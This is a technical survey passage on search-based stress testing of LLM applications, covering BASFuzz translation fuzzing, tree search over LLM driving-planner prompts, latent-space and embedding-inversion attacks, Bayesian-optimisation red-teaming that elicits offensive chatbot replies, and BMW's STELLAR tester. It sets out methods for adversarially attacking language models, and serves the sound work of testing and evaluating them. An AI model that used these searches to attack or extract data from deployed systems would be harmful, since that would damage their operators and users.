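Greedy search gets stuck at local optima, and beam search can too if all its texts have become similar. Simulated annealing is meant to avoid this by sometimes accepting a text that is worse than the current one.

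Let Δ be the change in the objective, with positive values meaning improvement. Annealing always accepts an improvement, and accepts a worse text with probability

p = e^(Δ/T),

where T is called the temperature. (This has nothing to do with the temperature setting of a language model.) If Δ is −0.1, the probability is 90% at T = 1, 37% at T = 0.1, and less than 0.01% at T = 0.01. The search starts hot and wanders widely, then cools until it accepts almost nothing but improvements.

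By BASFuzz's formulas, annealing rejects few candidates. The temperature after t rounds is 1/(1 + 0.3 ln(1 + t)), which falls only to 0.58 after ten rounds and 0.42 after a hundred. Even after a hundred rounds, a text whose BLEU is 0.1 higher than the original's would have a 79% chance of acceptance. BASFuzz also measures Δ from the original text rather than the latest one, so it automatically accepts any text that translates worse than the original.

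BASFuzz keeps the best text found so far in the next beam with a probability of at least 90%, and fills the other places by a random draw that favours low BLEU scores. The width of the beam varies between two and six texts, depending on the entropy of the scores. Entropy is highest when many candidates score about the same, so the beam tends to widen in that case.

Xiao and colleagues tested the contribution of these parts on Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, using the same set of edits throughout:

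| Search method | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard beam search | 54.7% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| With annealing | 57.7% | 69.0% | 65.5% |
| With variable width | 56.7% | 65.7% | 63.3% |
| With both | 64.6% | 72.7% | 69.9% |

The full method's success rate was 8 to 10 percentage points higher than that of standard beam search, with slightly fewer queries per success. This is the paper's best evidence for the search itself. The gain is much larger than Yoo and colleagues got from doubling the beam width, which suggests that a beam of similar size can do better if it is less strict about keeping only the top-scoring candidates. However, the test covered only one model, and the edits mattered about as much as the search. The success rate fell by 8 to 13 points when BASFuzz took its synonyms from an ordinary WordNet dictionary instead.

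### What BASFuzz found

The main experiment tested five open models from 2024, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on 1,000 texts in each of the three languages. BASFuzz succeeded on 77.7% of texts, averaged over the 15 combinations of language and model. The 90.3% in the paper's abstract is the result for the best combination, German with Llama 3 70B. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The average success rate was 86% on Llama 3 70B and 69% on the much smaller Phi-4.

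| Method | Average success rate in translation |
|---|---|
| BASFuzz | 77.7% |
| MORPHEUS | 72.4% |
| ABS | 62.9% |
| ABFS | 58.7% |
| VFA | 58.5% |
| Seq2Sick | 49.6% |
| GreedyFuzz | 4.9% |

MORPHEUS, the strongest rival, changes the grammatical forms of words. It came within six points of BASFuzz but altered 17.4% of the words, compared with 3.7% for BASFuzz, and needed 591 more queries per success. BASFuzz took 83% less time per success, about seven minutes instead of 43. On Phi-4, BASFuzz averaged 149 queries per success for Czech, 287 for German and 188 for Russian.

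Greedy search can do well on this task. MORPHEUS, which Morris and colleagues list as a greedy search, succeeded on 72.4% of texts, compared with 4.9% for GreedyFuzz, which Xiao and colleagues built as a simple comparison. Since both methods are greedy, something else must explain most of the difference, perhaps the edits each one permits. BASFuzz and MORPHEUS also differ in their edits as well as their search methods, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

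It is also unclear how many of the successes are real translation errors. Xiao and colleagues measure how noticeable the edits are by the share of words changed, because this is more reproducible than human judgement. A low share does not show that the meaning survived, since changing a single word can reverse it. Most of TextFooler's successes disappeared once its synonym swaps had to preserve the meaning. BASFuzz might lose fewer, but its 77.7% should not be read as the share of texts that have a meaning-preserving variant the model mistranslates.

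The transfer tests leave the same doubt. Between 84% and 90% of the texts that BASFuzz found using Phi-4 also counted as failures on Llama 3 70B, which is about the success rate of searches run directly on Llama. The two models may share weaknesses, as Xiao and colleagues believe, but a text whose meaning no longer matches its reference translation would score low on any model. Such mismatches can't explain all the failures, because only 49% to 66% of the texts found using Llama also counted as failures on Phi-4.

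BASFuzz also found failures in the classification of financial news, general news and film reviews. It searched for edits that lowered the model's confidence in the original label, and counted a changed label as a failure. It succeeded on 78.3% of texts on average, compared with 73.3% for ABS, the best rival method. This oracle is simpler than BLEU, but it still assumes that the edits don't change the correct label.

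### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search discards a branch permanently once better ones have filled the beam. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and can return to any part of it. It repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, follow the most promising branch at each level until reaching a text that has an untried edit.
2. **Expansion.** Make that edit and add the new text to the tree.
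3. **Evaluation.** Run the application on the new text and score the response.
4. **Backing up.** Update the number of visits and the mean score of every branch on the path from the root to the new text.

In games, tree search usually evaluates a position by playing random moves until the game ends, because an unfinished game has no result. An edited request is already complete, so the judge can score the response immediately.

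The selection step has to divide trials between branches that have scored well and branches that the search has seldom tried. A common rule is to choose the branch with the highest value of

mean score + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the text at which the branches meet, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term grows when the search neglects a branch and shrinks when it visits that branch again.

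Suppose the search has tried ten variants of the restaurant request. Scores now range from 0 to 1, a higher score means a worse response, and c is 1.4.

| Branch | Visits | Mean score | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a spelling mistake | 6 | 0.5 | 1.4 × √(2.303 / 6) = 0.87 | 1.37 |
| Put the rating first | 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 × √(2.303 / 4) = 1.06 | 1.46 |

The search picks the branch that puts the rating first, even though spelling mistakes have scored higher so far. If the new text scores 0.4, the branch's mean stays at 0.4 and its total falls to 1.37. The spelling branch's total rises to 1.39, because N has grown to 11, and the search goes back to spelling mistakes. If the new text scores 0.9, the rating branch's mean rises to 0.5 and its total to 1.47, so the search continues with that branch.

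The constant c has to suit the scale of the scores. With c = 0.2, the spelling branch would have won the first comparison by 0.62 to 0.55. With c = 0, the search would follow the best mean and might never return to the other branch. On a scale from 1 to 5, the differences between scores are larger, so c = 1.4 would cause less exploration.

Averaging can also hide a failure. If one variant in a branch causes a terrible response and nine cause good ones, the branch has a low mean failure score. The search should therefore record the worst response separately. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) stores the highest-scoring path of the whole search, since that path may never become a permanent part of the tree.

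A text can also have more possible edits than the search has trials, so a search that tried every edit once before repeating any would never return to one. Lee and colleagues use progressive widening, which allows a new branch only while the number of branches is below k × N^α, where N is the number of visits to the text. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, a text could have at most ten branches after 100 visits, so the search would use most of its trials on branches it had already opened.

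### From aircraft to language models

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They used a flight simulator to search for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

The search chooses the disturbances in the simulation, such as the pilots' actions, and receives rewards for them:

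- a fixed reward if the simulation ends in a near collision;
- a penalty equal to the distance between the aircraft if it does not;
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, at every step along the way.

Like a judge's graded score, the distance lets the search compare two safe flights by how close they came to disaster. Adding the logarithms favours sequences that are likely as a whole. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure because almost any system fails if the circumstances are bad enough. No driver can avoid an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment, so we learn little about the driver from that collision.

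According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since extended the method to self-driving cars and language models.

### Stress-testing an LLM driver

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to test LLM planners, which are language models that choose the next action of a vehicle or robot. Each model drives a simulated car by reading a description of that car and the five nearest ones, then choosing to merge left, merge right, accelerate, slow down or carry on.

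The search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes the description. It can make nine edits: ask for conservative driving, ask for aggressive driving, remove the positions, the speeds, the accelerations or the lane details, remove the worked examples, add noise to the measurements, or shuffle the order of the details. Removing details and adding noise imitate faulty sensors, while the other edits test the wording of the prompt.

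The tree is large but contains few distinct prompts. There are two driving styles, and the examples, noise and shuffling can each be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. At least one of the four kinds of sensor data must remain, which gives 15 combinations. The total is 16 × 15 = 240 settings, which the search can reach by thousands of different sequences of edits. The program stores the replies for each setting so that it never requests them twice.

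For each setting, the model gives five replies. In most of the tests, the score measures how much these replies disagree, using their entropy. Five identical actions score 0 and five different actions score 1. Three of one and two of another score about 0.42. The reward for an edit is the change in this score,

r = U(new setting) − U(old setting),

so the rewards along a path add up to the score of its final setting.

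Some edits changed the level of disagreement sharply. In one scenario, Llama 3.2 3B chose to slow down all five times when the description was in random order and the examples were missing. Removing the lane details as well raised a related measure of disagreement from 0 to 0.94. Elsewhere in the same tree, shuffling the details lowered it from 0.87 to 0. These are the most extreme cases in that tree, but they show that one setting's score may be a poor guide to the scores of its neighbours, which makes guided search harder.

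Disagreement doesn't always mean failure, because several actions may be equally safe. A model that accelerates into the car ahead all five times also gets a perfect score for consistency. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also tried an objective based on the simulator's own reward, which falls when the car crashes. Changed decisions are easier to interpret for some edits than others. If an edit removes the other cars' speeds, the model may have good reason to act differently, but the order of the details should make no difference. In a preliminary study, shuffling the details drastically affected how consistently the models acted.

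The main experiment used three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3 8B, with 20 traffic scenarios for each. The researchers compared a search of the whole space with two partial searches that covered about 60 of the 240 settings. One partial search allowed at most five edits in a row and the other allowed seven. The table gives the share of visited settings in which the model chose more than two different actions, using entropy as the objective:

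| Model | Whole space | Up to five edits | Up to seven edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| All three | 46% | 47% | 45% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can characterise a model efficiently. Their figures support using a quarter of the settings to estimate how unstable the model is overall, but they give less support for using the search to find failures. The share of unstable settings was no higher in the partial searches than in the whole space, and sixty settings drawn at random would probably give about the same result.

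This test might underrate the search, because Llama was unstable in more than half of all settings, which left little room for improvement, and because a count of settings with more than two actions does not measure how quickly a search finds the worst ones. A direct comparison with random sampling would show whether it does. A tester could also try every setting in a space this small. Five replies for each of 240 settings come to 1,200 calls per scenario, and the researchers put the cost of 20 scenarios at $95 with Claude Sonnet 4, at September 2025 prices. Tree search would save more in a space with many more possible edits.

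The researchers also tested whether the trees could predict when the model would be uncertain in new traffic. For each new moment, they used the tree from the most similar of the 20 scenarios. For Qwen, trees of the whole space ranked an uncertain moment above a certain one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Partial trees scored 69% and 73%. For Llama, the two partial trees scored 45% and 88%, and the whole tree scored 63%, so the method was not reliable across models. Trees based on the simulator's reward yielded prompts that made Qwen crash, but not consistently. The researchers attribute this partly to having only 20 scenarios.

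Other tree searches use questions with known answers, which makes failures easier to recognise. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) edits such questions and ranks each version by the model's success rate and the number of edits, with a penalty for going deeper into the tree. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search on two levels. The upper level divides trials between two strategies for writing new questions, and the lower level selects an earlier question to build on, favouring those that have led to failures or have seldom been explored. Every question has a verified answer, so the search counts wrong answers instead of using disagreement as a sign of failure.

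## Latent-space search: from vectors back to text

Tree search changes a text word by word. In his talk, Tang also suggested searching among vectors. An embedding model turns a whole text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together in the space of these vectors, called a latent space. The search chooses a point in this space, turns it back into text and sends the text to the application. AI Engineer's account of the talk describes this idea in one line and reports no results.

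Searching over vectors is appealing because, unlike texts, any two vectors have other vectors between them. A decoder, a model that writes text from a vector, might turn the point halfway between the vectors for "Direct me to an Italian restaurant" and "I could do with some pizza" into a request that resembles both. A small step in the space can also change several words at once, which helps when changing any single word makes the text worse.

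It is easy to confuse this with two other techniques that also replace text with numbers:

| Technique | What the numbers represent | How the tester gets a text |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous relaxation | The probability of each token at each position | Draw one token per position |
| Latent-space search | A whole text, which may not exist yet | A decoder writes it |
| Score prediction | A whole text that already exists | The tester already has it |

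### Mixing tokens: GBDA

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA, which did much worse than token-swapping methods in the ARCA experiments. It is a continuous relaxation, meaning that it replaces the choice of one token with a mixture of all of them, and it needs white-box access. At each position, the model reads a weighted average of the token embeddings,

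e(π) = Σ πⱼ e(j),

where πⱼ is the probability of token j and e(j) is its embedding. A small change in the probabilities causes a small change in the average, so gradient descent can adjust every position at once. For a 13-token restaurant request and Llama 3's vocabulary, it would have about 1.7 million numbers to adjust.

The application needs text, so GBDA draws one token for each position according to the probabilities. A mixture that scores well can produce text that scores badly, because the model may respond to an average of embeddings differently than to any of the individual tokens. Suppose each embedding were a single number e, with "hot" at 1 and "cold" at −1, and the objective were 1 − e². An even mixture would average 0 and get the highest possible score, 1, but either word alone would score 0.

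GBDA also draws each token independently. Suppose "fish and chips" and "bread and butter" both score well, and the search ends with "fish" and "bread" equally likely as the first word and "chips" and "butter" equally likely as the last. Half the texts drawn will then contain "fish and butter" or "bread and chips". If a text had five such pairs, only one draw in 32 would match all five correctly.

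To keep the mixtures close to single tokens, Guo and colleagues adjust a weight θⱼ for each token and calculate the probabilities as

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + gₖ)/T),

where each g is random noise and T is yet another setting called temperature. With two tokens whose values of θ + g are 2 and 1, the mixture is 73% to 27% at T = 1 and 99.995% to 0.005% at T = 0.1. A low temperature makes the mixtures more like real text, but it also makes the objective less smooth, which is what the relaxation was for.

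Some drawn texts still fail to fool the classifier, so GBDA draws up to 100 and stops at the first that succeeds. In one test, this reduced a news classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 6.6%. The objective also rewards fluency and similarity to the original. The paper's examples generated without the fluency term contain run-together and nonsensical words. The similarity term doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives. Even with both terms, an item about Turkey's talks to join the European Union was changed to describe accession talks with Barcelona.

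More recent methods handle the conversion differently. *EmbedGrad* (2025), a method for improving prompts, never turns its optimised vectors into text. The vectors can blend "analyze" with "evaluate" in ways that no wording can, but they can't be used to test an application that accepts only text. *EDITOR* (2025), which reconstructs the prompt that produced an image, found that replacing a vector with the nearest tokens severely changes its meaning, and uses a trained decoder instead.

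Zheng and Fang (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, look for concepts that an image generator adds when the prompt doesn't call for them. Their search blends the token embeddings of two earlier prompts, then converts the result to real tokens before scoring it. The conversion may still undo the intended change, but every score is for a usable text.

### Encode, perturb, decode, test

An early example of searching a generator's latent space comes from Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They trained a generator, G, to write sentences from vectors of 100 numbers, and an inverter, I, to find the vector for a given sentence. Their method works as follows:

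1. Encode the original sentence x as the vector I(x).
2. Perturb the vector by adding random noise.
3. Decode each new vector z into a sentence G(z).
4. Test whether the classifier f gives the new sentence a different label.

The aim is to find the vector z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x). The simple version tries vectors near the original and moves outwards until the label changes. Another version starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, which takes about a quarter of the time. Both versions need only black-box access.

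The main text experiment used textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zhao and colleagues altered the second sentence of each pair and measured how far its vector had to move before the classifier changed its answer. They tested three classifiers on 1,260 sentences. For two of the classifiers, they also asked people to rate altered versions of 20 sentences.

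| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance moved | Rated grammatical | Rated similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 62% | 0.12 | – | – |
| LSTM | 70% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

More accurate classifiers needed larger changes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance can be used to compare classifiers without labelled data. But the method counts any changed label as a success and assumes that small movements don't change the correct answer. For the best classifier, raters judged the altered sentence similar to the original only 58% of the time, so some of the new labels may well have been right. Even a perfect classifier would have a finite distance, because a large enough movement changes the correct answer.

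The paper's examples show how quickly meaning can drift. Small movements in the latent space from a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage produced fluent sentences about an acoustic guitar, an accordion, and a man playing with an elephant. The generator was also trained only on sentences of up to ten words, so it could not have produced most of what drivers say to an assistant.

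Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of changed meanings when testing the October 2017 version of Google Translate. They searched for English sentences with two verbs whose German translations had only one. This check compares each altered sentence with its own translation, so it works even if the alteration changed the meaning. In one case, people "eating" in a living room became people sitting in a "Wohnzimmeressen", roughly a living-room meal. They suggest that the system often dropped English verbs ending in "-ing", but they give examples rather than a failure rate.

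Researchers still use latent-space search to test image classifiers. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes methods that interpolate between vectors, add noise or run a guided search. One of them, Mimicry, looks for images on the boundary between two labels, where the classifier is about equally confident in both. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that changing a vector instead of the pixels keeps the image plausible and gives the tester more control over what changes. Decoding a vector into an image is easier than decoding one into text, because an image can tolerate slightly wrong pixels, but one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a request.

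### Recovering text from an embedding

Zhao and colleagues trained their generator and inverter to work together. Tang's version starts from an embedding model, which only turns text into vectors, so the tester needs a way to reverse it. Researchers call this embedding inversion. Given a vector e and an embedding model φ, the task is to find the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e),

the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

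Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked whether a company that stores only embeddings keeps its texts private. In their method, Vec2Text, a trained model guesses the text and a second model repeatedly corrects the guess. The second model takes as input the target vector, the vector of the current guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025).

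In one example, the target was a sentence about a German painter. The first guess had a similarity of 0.85, but it gave the wrong birth date and birthplace and left out the painter's nationality. The second reached 0.99 but still had the wrong day and town. The fourth matched the original exactly.

Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word, using 50 rounds of correction and a beam search that kept the guesses with the closest embeddings. Without the beam search, it recovered 41%, and the initial guess alone was never exactly right. Its performance fell sharply on longer or less familiar texts:

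| Text and embedding model | Average length in tokens | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, GTR-base | 32 | 92% |
| Web passages, OpenAI ada-002 | 32 | 61% |
| Web passages, OpenAI ada-002 | 81 | 8% |
| Clinical notes, GTR-base | up to 32 | 26% |

Vec2Text is still in use. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applied it to commercial embedding models, but with different data and settings, so its results do not show whether the 92% figure would hold for those models.

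All these experiments start from the vector of a real text. A search would often choose vectors that no text produces exactly, and one of the paper's tests suggests that this could be a serious problem. Morris and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings to see whether it would prevent the text from being recovered. A small amount lowered a standard measure of retrieval quality only from 0.302 to 0.296, so the vectors were still close to their original meanings, but it lowered the BLEU score of the recovered text from 80 to 10.

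This result is not decisive for testing. Vec2Text was trained only on clean embeddings, and a decoder trained on noisy ones might do better. A tester also doesn't need the exact wording, as long as the decoded text keeps whatever caused the low score. But the wording may often be the cause. If an assistant fails because of a spelling mistake, a decoder that writes tidy English will probably correct the mistake and so remove the cause of the failure.

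### Blending prompts

Bystroński, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *LatentPrompt*, used the full cycle of encoding and decoding to improve prompts for labelling the sentiment of financial news. They began with five prompts written by GPT-4o and computed the embedding of each. They then blended random pairs,

e_new = λe₁ + (1 − λ)e₂,

with λ near 0.5, and had a language model turn the results into 15 new prompts. They chose three using separate validation data. The best new prompt had a test accuracy of 78.14%, compared with 75.36% for the best original.

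Some of the decoded prompts were incoherent, and some had lost the placeholder for the text to be labelled, so the researchers had the language model rewrite the prompts in the format of the originals. This makes it harder to tell what the vectors contributed, because the same model might have found an equally good prompt by paraphrasing the originals 15 times, and the experiment did not test this. The experiment also covered only one task. It used a single round of random blending, so the scores never guided the search.

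### Predicting which text to test next

Vectors can also help a tester who has no decoder. Bayesian optimisation builds a model of the score that takes little compute and uses it to choose each test. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of an untested text from the scores of texts with nearby vectors. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is greater for texts far from those already tested.

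A common rule is to test the candidate with the highest expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)],

where f(x) is the candidate's unknown score, f⁺ is the highest score so far and E is the average over the values that the model considers possible. In this invented example, a higher score means a worse response from the restaurant assistant, and the highest so far is 0.6:

| Candidate | Predicted score | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected improvement |
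|---|---|---|---|
| Slight rewording of a tested request | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Looser rewording | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.023 |
| Request unlike any tested so far | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.030 |

The search tests the unfamiliar request because it has the best chance of beating 0.6 by a wide margin, even though its predicted score is the lowest. The search then updates the model with the result, which may lead it back to the rewordings.

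Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used this approach to find messages that lead chatbots to reply offensively. In the basic version, the search chooses from a fixed pool of 63,000 to a million messages, so it never has to decode a vector into text. The objective penalizes messages that resemble failures already found, which discourages near-copies.

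With budgets of 5,000 to 20,000 queries, the method consistently found more failures than random selection from the same pool, often two to four times as many. A version that also replaced words in the messages usually found more still. On some pools, though, picking the messages that were themselves most offensive did almost as well as Bayesian optimisation given the same information. A classifier judged the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the failures may be its mistakes.

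These budgets are large for a developer. At five seconds a query, 20,000 queries would take about 28 hours. Fitting a Gaussian process also becomes slow as results accumulate, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of results. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted theirs to a subset.

*Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) optimises system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, with a budget of only 30 evaluations. Ordinary text embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and a Gaussian process can learn almost nothing from 30 points in so large a space. Keeping only the main directions of variation would not solve this, because the biggest differences between texts may have nothing to do with the score.

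They instead had a language model propose a few properties that might matter for the task and rate every prompt on each one from 0 to 1. The Gaussian process selected a promising set of ratings, and the language model wrote a prompt to match, then revised it where its ratings missed the target. Across ten tasks, this gave the best overall results of the five methods compared. The budget of 30 counts only prompt evaluations, and the method also needed many calls to the language model that rated and wrote the prompts.

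### Do nearby vectors have similar scores?

A guided search of a latent space, like score prediction, works only if texts with nearby vectors tend to get similar scores. Lin and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They prove that the prompt x their method finds falls short of the best prompt x* by at most

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ δ + 2BLη.

Here δ is how far x falls short according to the approximate model, and η is the greatest distance between the language model's ratings and an ideal set of coordinates. The product BL limits how much the score can change per unit of distance in those ideal coordinates. It is a Lipschitz constant, which Tang says LLM applications lack. If BL is very large, the bound is useless. The proof assumes that scores are smooth and doesn't establish that real scores are.

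Zhu and colleagues estimated how smoothly accuracy varies across system prompts. They measured the distance between two prompts as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and fitted a curve in which the correlation between the accuracies of two prompts at distance d is e^(−d/a). A larger a means that accuracy varies more smoothly.

| Task | Prompts | a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
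|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling financial terms | 96 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Operating apps | 58 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The assumption therefore held well for one task and only over short distances for the other two. These figures probably overstate how well it would hold in a search for failures, because they leave out measurement noise and the fitted curve cannot show a negative correlation. The prompts were also the better ones from each round, and each accuracy figure was an average over many examples.

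For test inputs, the best evidence here that vectors and scores are related is that Lee and colleagues' predictions beat random choice. But whether a reply is offensive probably depends a lot on the message's topic, which embeddings capture well. Other failures depend on details that barely change the vector. The second guess about the German painter had the wrong birthday and town but a similarity of 0.99. Similarly, requests for a restaurant "rated minimum 4" and "rated maximum 4" probably have very similar vectors. If the assistant handles the first correctly but ignores the word "maximum" in the second, a Gaussian process fitted to the first request but not the second will confidently predict a good response to both.

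## Evolutionary search over features: STELLAR and in-car assistants

STELLAR, which Sorokin and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich published in January 2026, searches over numbers that each stand for a feature on the testers' list. A language model then turns those features into text. In a search over embeddings, the numbers have no agreed meaning, so testers need a decoder to see what text they represent.

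Together, the features of a request form its feature vector. For navigation requests, the vector has 13 entries:

- six for content: venue type, cuisine, rating, price, payment method and parking;
- four for style: politeness, slang, how indirectly the driver asks, and how far the driver treats the assistant as a person;
- three for errors: missing words, fillers such as "hm", and homophones, which are words that sound alike.

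Drivers speak to the assistant, but the tests send it text to keep background noise out of the results. Errors in this text imitate some of the mistakes that speech recognition would make.

### From numbers to a sentence

STELLAR uses evolutionary search. It keeps a population of 20 feature vectors, which are random at first, and breeds new ones from those that caused the worst responses.

The program has to encode the vectors as numbers before it can breed them. If a feature's values have no natural order, each value gets a whole number, so a hospital, a bar and a restaurant become 0, 1 and 2. If the values have an order, each becomes its position in the list, counting from zero, divided by the length of the list. Ratings of 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

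This invented example starts from the usual restaurant request and shows five of the 13 features:

| | Venue | Cuisine | Rating | Slang | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent | restaurant | Italian | 4 | neutral | none |
| Other parent | bar | German | 5 | slangy | none |
| Child after crossover | restaurant | Italian | 4.5 | slangy | none |
| Child after mutation | restaurant | Italian | 4.5 | slangy | one |

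Crossover combines two parents. For a feature with no order, the child takes its value from one parent or the other, because a number in between would be meaningless: halfway between a hospital and a restaurant is a bar. For ordered features, STELLAR uses simulated binary crossover, which calculates two new values from the parents' values p₁ and p₂:

c₁ = ½[(1 + β)p₁ + (1 − β)p₂], c₂ = ½[(1 − β)p₁ + (1 + β)p₂].

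Here β is a random number. At β = 1 the children have the same values as their parents, and at β = 0 both children have the value halfway between the parents' values. With β = 0.1, parent ratings of 4 and 5 give children of 0.475 and 0.525, and the closest rating on the list to both is 4.5.

Mutation then changes each feature with 7% probability, so a child gets just under one random change on average. In the example, mutation adds a filler word. Rules also remove features that make no sense together, such as the cuisine in a request for a car repair shop.

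STELLAR prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the finished vector and ten example requests to write a human-sounding request of at most 12 words. The model might write, "Hook me up with, um, an Italian restaurant rated at least 4.5." STELLAR discards the request if it is too similar to another one (a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their embeddings). Otherwise it sends the request to the assistant.

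### Two scores and a threshold

STELLAR scores the assistant's sentence and its list of venues separately, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and searches for inputs that lower both scores.

For the sentence, GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge. It marks the reply on a three-step scale for relevance (R), directness (D), which falls if the reply is long-winded, and follow-up (P), which rises if the reply offers a next step. The score is

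f₁ = 0.55R + 0.3D + 0.15P.

Sorokin and colleagues got the weights by fitting them to people's overall verdicts on sample replies, then checked them with experts at BMW.

For the venues, a program compares each one with what the feature vector asked for:

f₂ = Σ wᵢ(1 − dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where dᵢ is the distance between the requested and actual values of feature i. The weight wᵢ is 2 for the venue type and 1 for everything else. If the assistant returns several venues, the best match counts. If the database has no suitable venue, an empty list scores 1.

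Suppose the assistant replies politely and briefly but offers an Italian restaurant rated 3.5. The encoded ratings differ by 0.5, so f₂ = (2 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The failure oracle reports a failure if either score is below 0.75, a threshold the researchers set halfway between a perfect 1 and a borderline 0.5. This response passes, even though the restaurant is rated one point lower than the driver wanted.

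The search can still use it, because a score of 0.875 is lower than the 1 that most requests get, which makes the vector likely to become a parent. If one of its children also leaves out a word and the assistant returns a Chinese restaurant rated 3.5, f₂ falls to (2 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625, and the search has found a failure. A pass-or-fail verdict during the search would not have distinguished the parent from vectors that score 1, but it is enough at the end, when the developer only needs to know which requests to look at. *Learning How to Search* (2021) describes such graded scores for ordinary programs, where they measure how close an input came to reaching a chosen branch of the code.

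Because each request has two scores, STELLAR compares requests using NSGA-II, a standard algorithm based on dominance. One request dominates another if it is no higher on either score and lower on at least one. A request with scores of 0.7 and 1 and another with scores of 1 and 0.6 don't dominate each other, so both are likely to survive, while a request that scores 1 on both drops out. When too many requests tie, the algorithm keeps those whose scores are least like the others', which prevents the search from narrowing to only wordy replies or only wrong venues.

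The threshold is sometimes more lenient than a driver would be. If the assistant answers the same request with a Chinese restaurant that has exactly the right rating, f₂ is 0.75, which is not below the threshold. The answer would therefore pass despite the wrong cuisine, unless the judge also marked the sentence down as only partly relevant. The assistant can ignore more of a request when the driver asks for more, because each feature then counts for less. With all six content features in the request, getting one wrong (other than the venue type) lowers the score by only a seventh.

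In other cases the threshold is strict. For example, if the judge's three-step scale is scored as 0, 0.5 and 1, a long-winded reply that offers the right restaurant and asks whether to start navigation gets 0.7 and counts as a failure.

### What the search found

Sorokin and colleagues tested two navigation assistants. One, which they built for research, takes its venues from Yelp's business listings. The other is BMW's industrial system, which looks up venues online and also answers questions about the car. Each run lasted three hours, enough time for about 1,000 requests, which could cover less than 0.01% of the 11,664,000 feature combinations. They repeated every run six times.

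The STELLAR paper compares its method with two others that do not use the scores. Random search draws feature vectors at random. Combinatorial testing picks vectors so that the tests cover as many combinations of any four features as possible, on the theory that a few features acting together cause most failures. All three methods use the same features.

Across the navigation and safety studies, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines, and up to 4.3 times as many. These differences were statistically significant and large. On the navigation assistants, the share of STELLAR's requests that failed ranged from 24% with GPT-5-Chat as the underlying model to 39% with Mistral 7B, a small open model. In the safety study, the share ranged from 27% with GPT-5-Chat to 80% with Mistral 7B.

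The researchers left out several small models that had failed on more than 90% of the navigation requests in preliminary tests. Guided search adds little for such models, because almost any request makes them fail.

To classify the failures in BMW's system, the researchers grouped the assistant's answers by similarity and sorted a sample from each group by hand into nine types. They then interviewed a BMW tester with seven years' experience, who considered all nine realistic and most of them severe. The tester had already seen most of them, including wrong ratings, empty replies, and searches that the assistant promised but never ran, but two were new. In one, a garbled request led the assistant to misread the name of a venue. In the other, the assistant told the driver to apply a payment filter, which was technical text that drivers should never see.

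STELLAR accounted for 83% of the misread names and 60% of the technical replies, which the researchers take as a sign that it is especially good at finding uncommon failures. The 83% supports this, but the 60% adds little, because a search that finds 2.5 times as many failures as each of two baselines would account for 56% of all failures anyway.

### Rewarding variety

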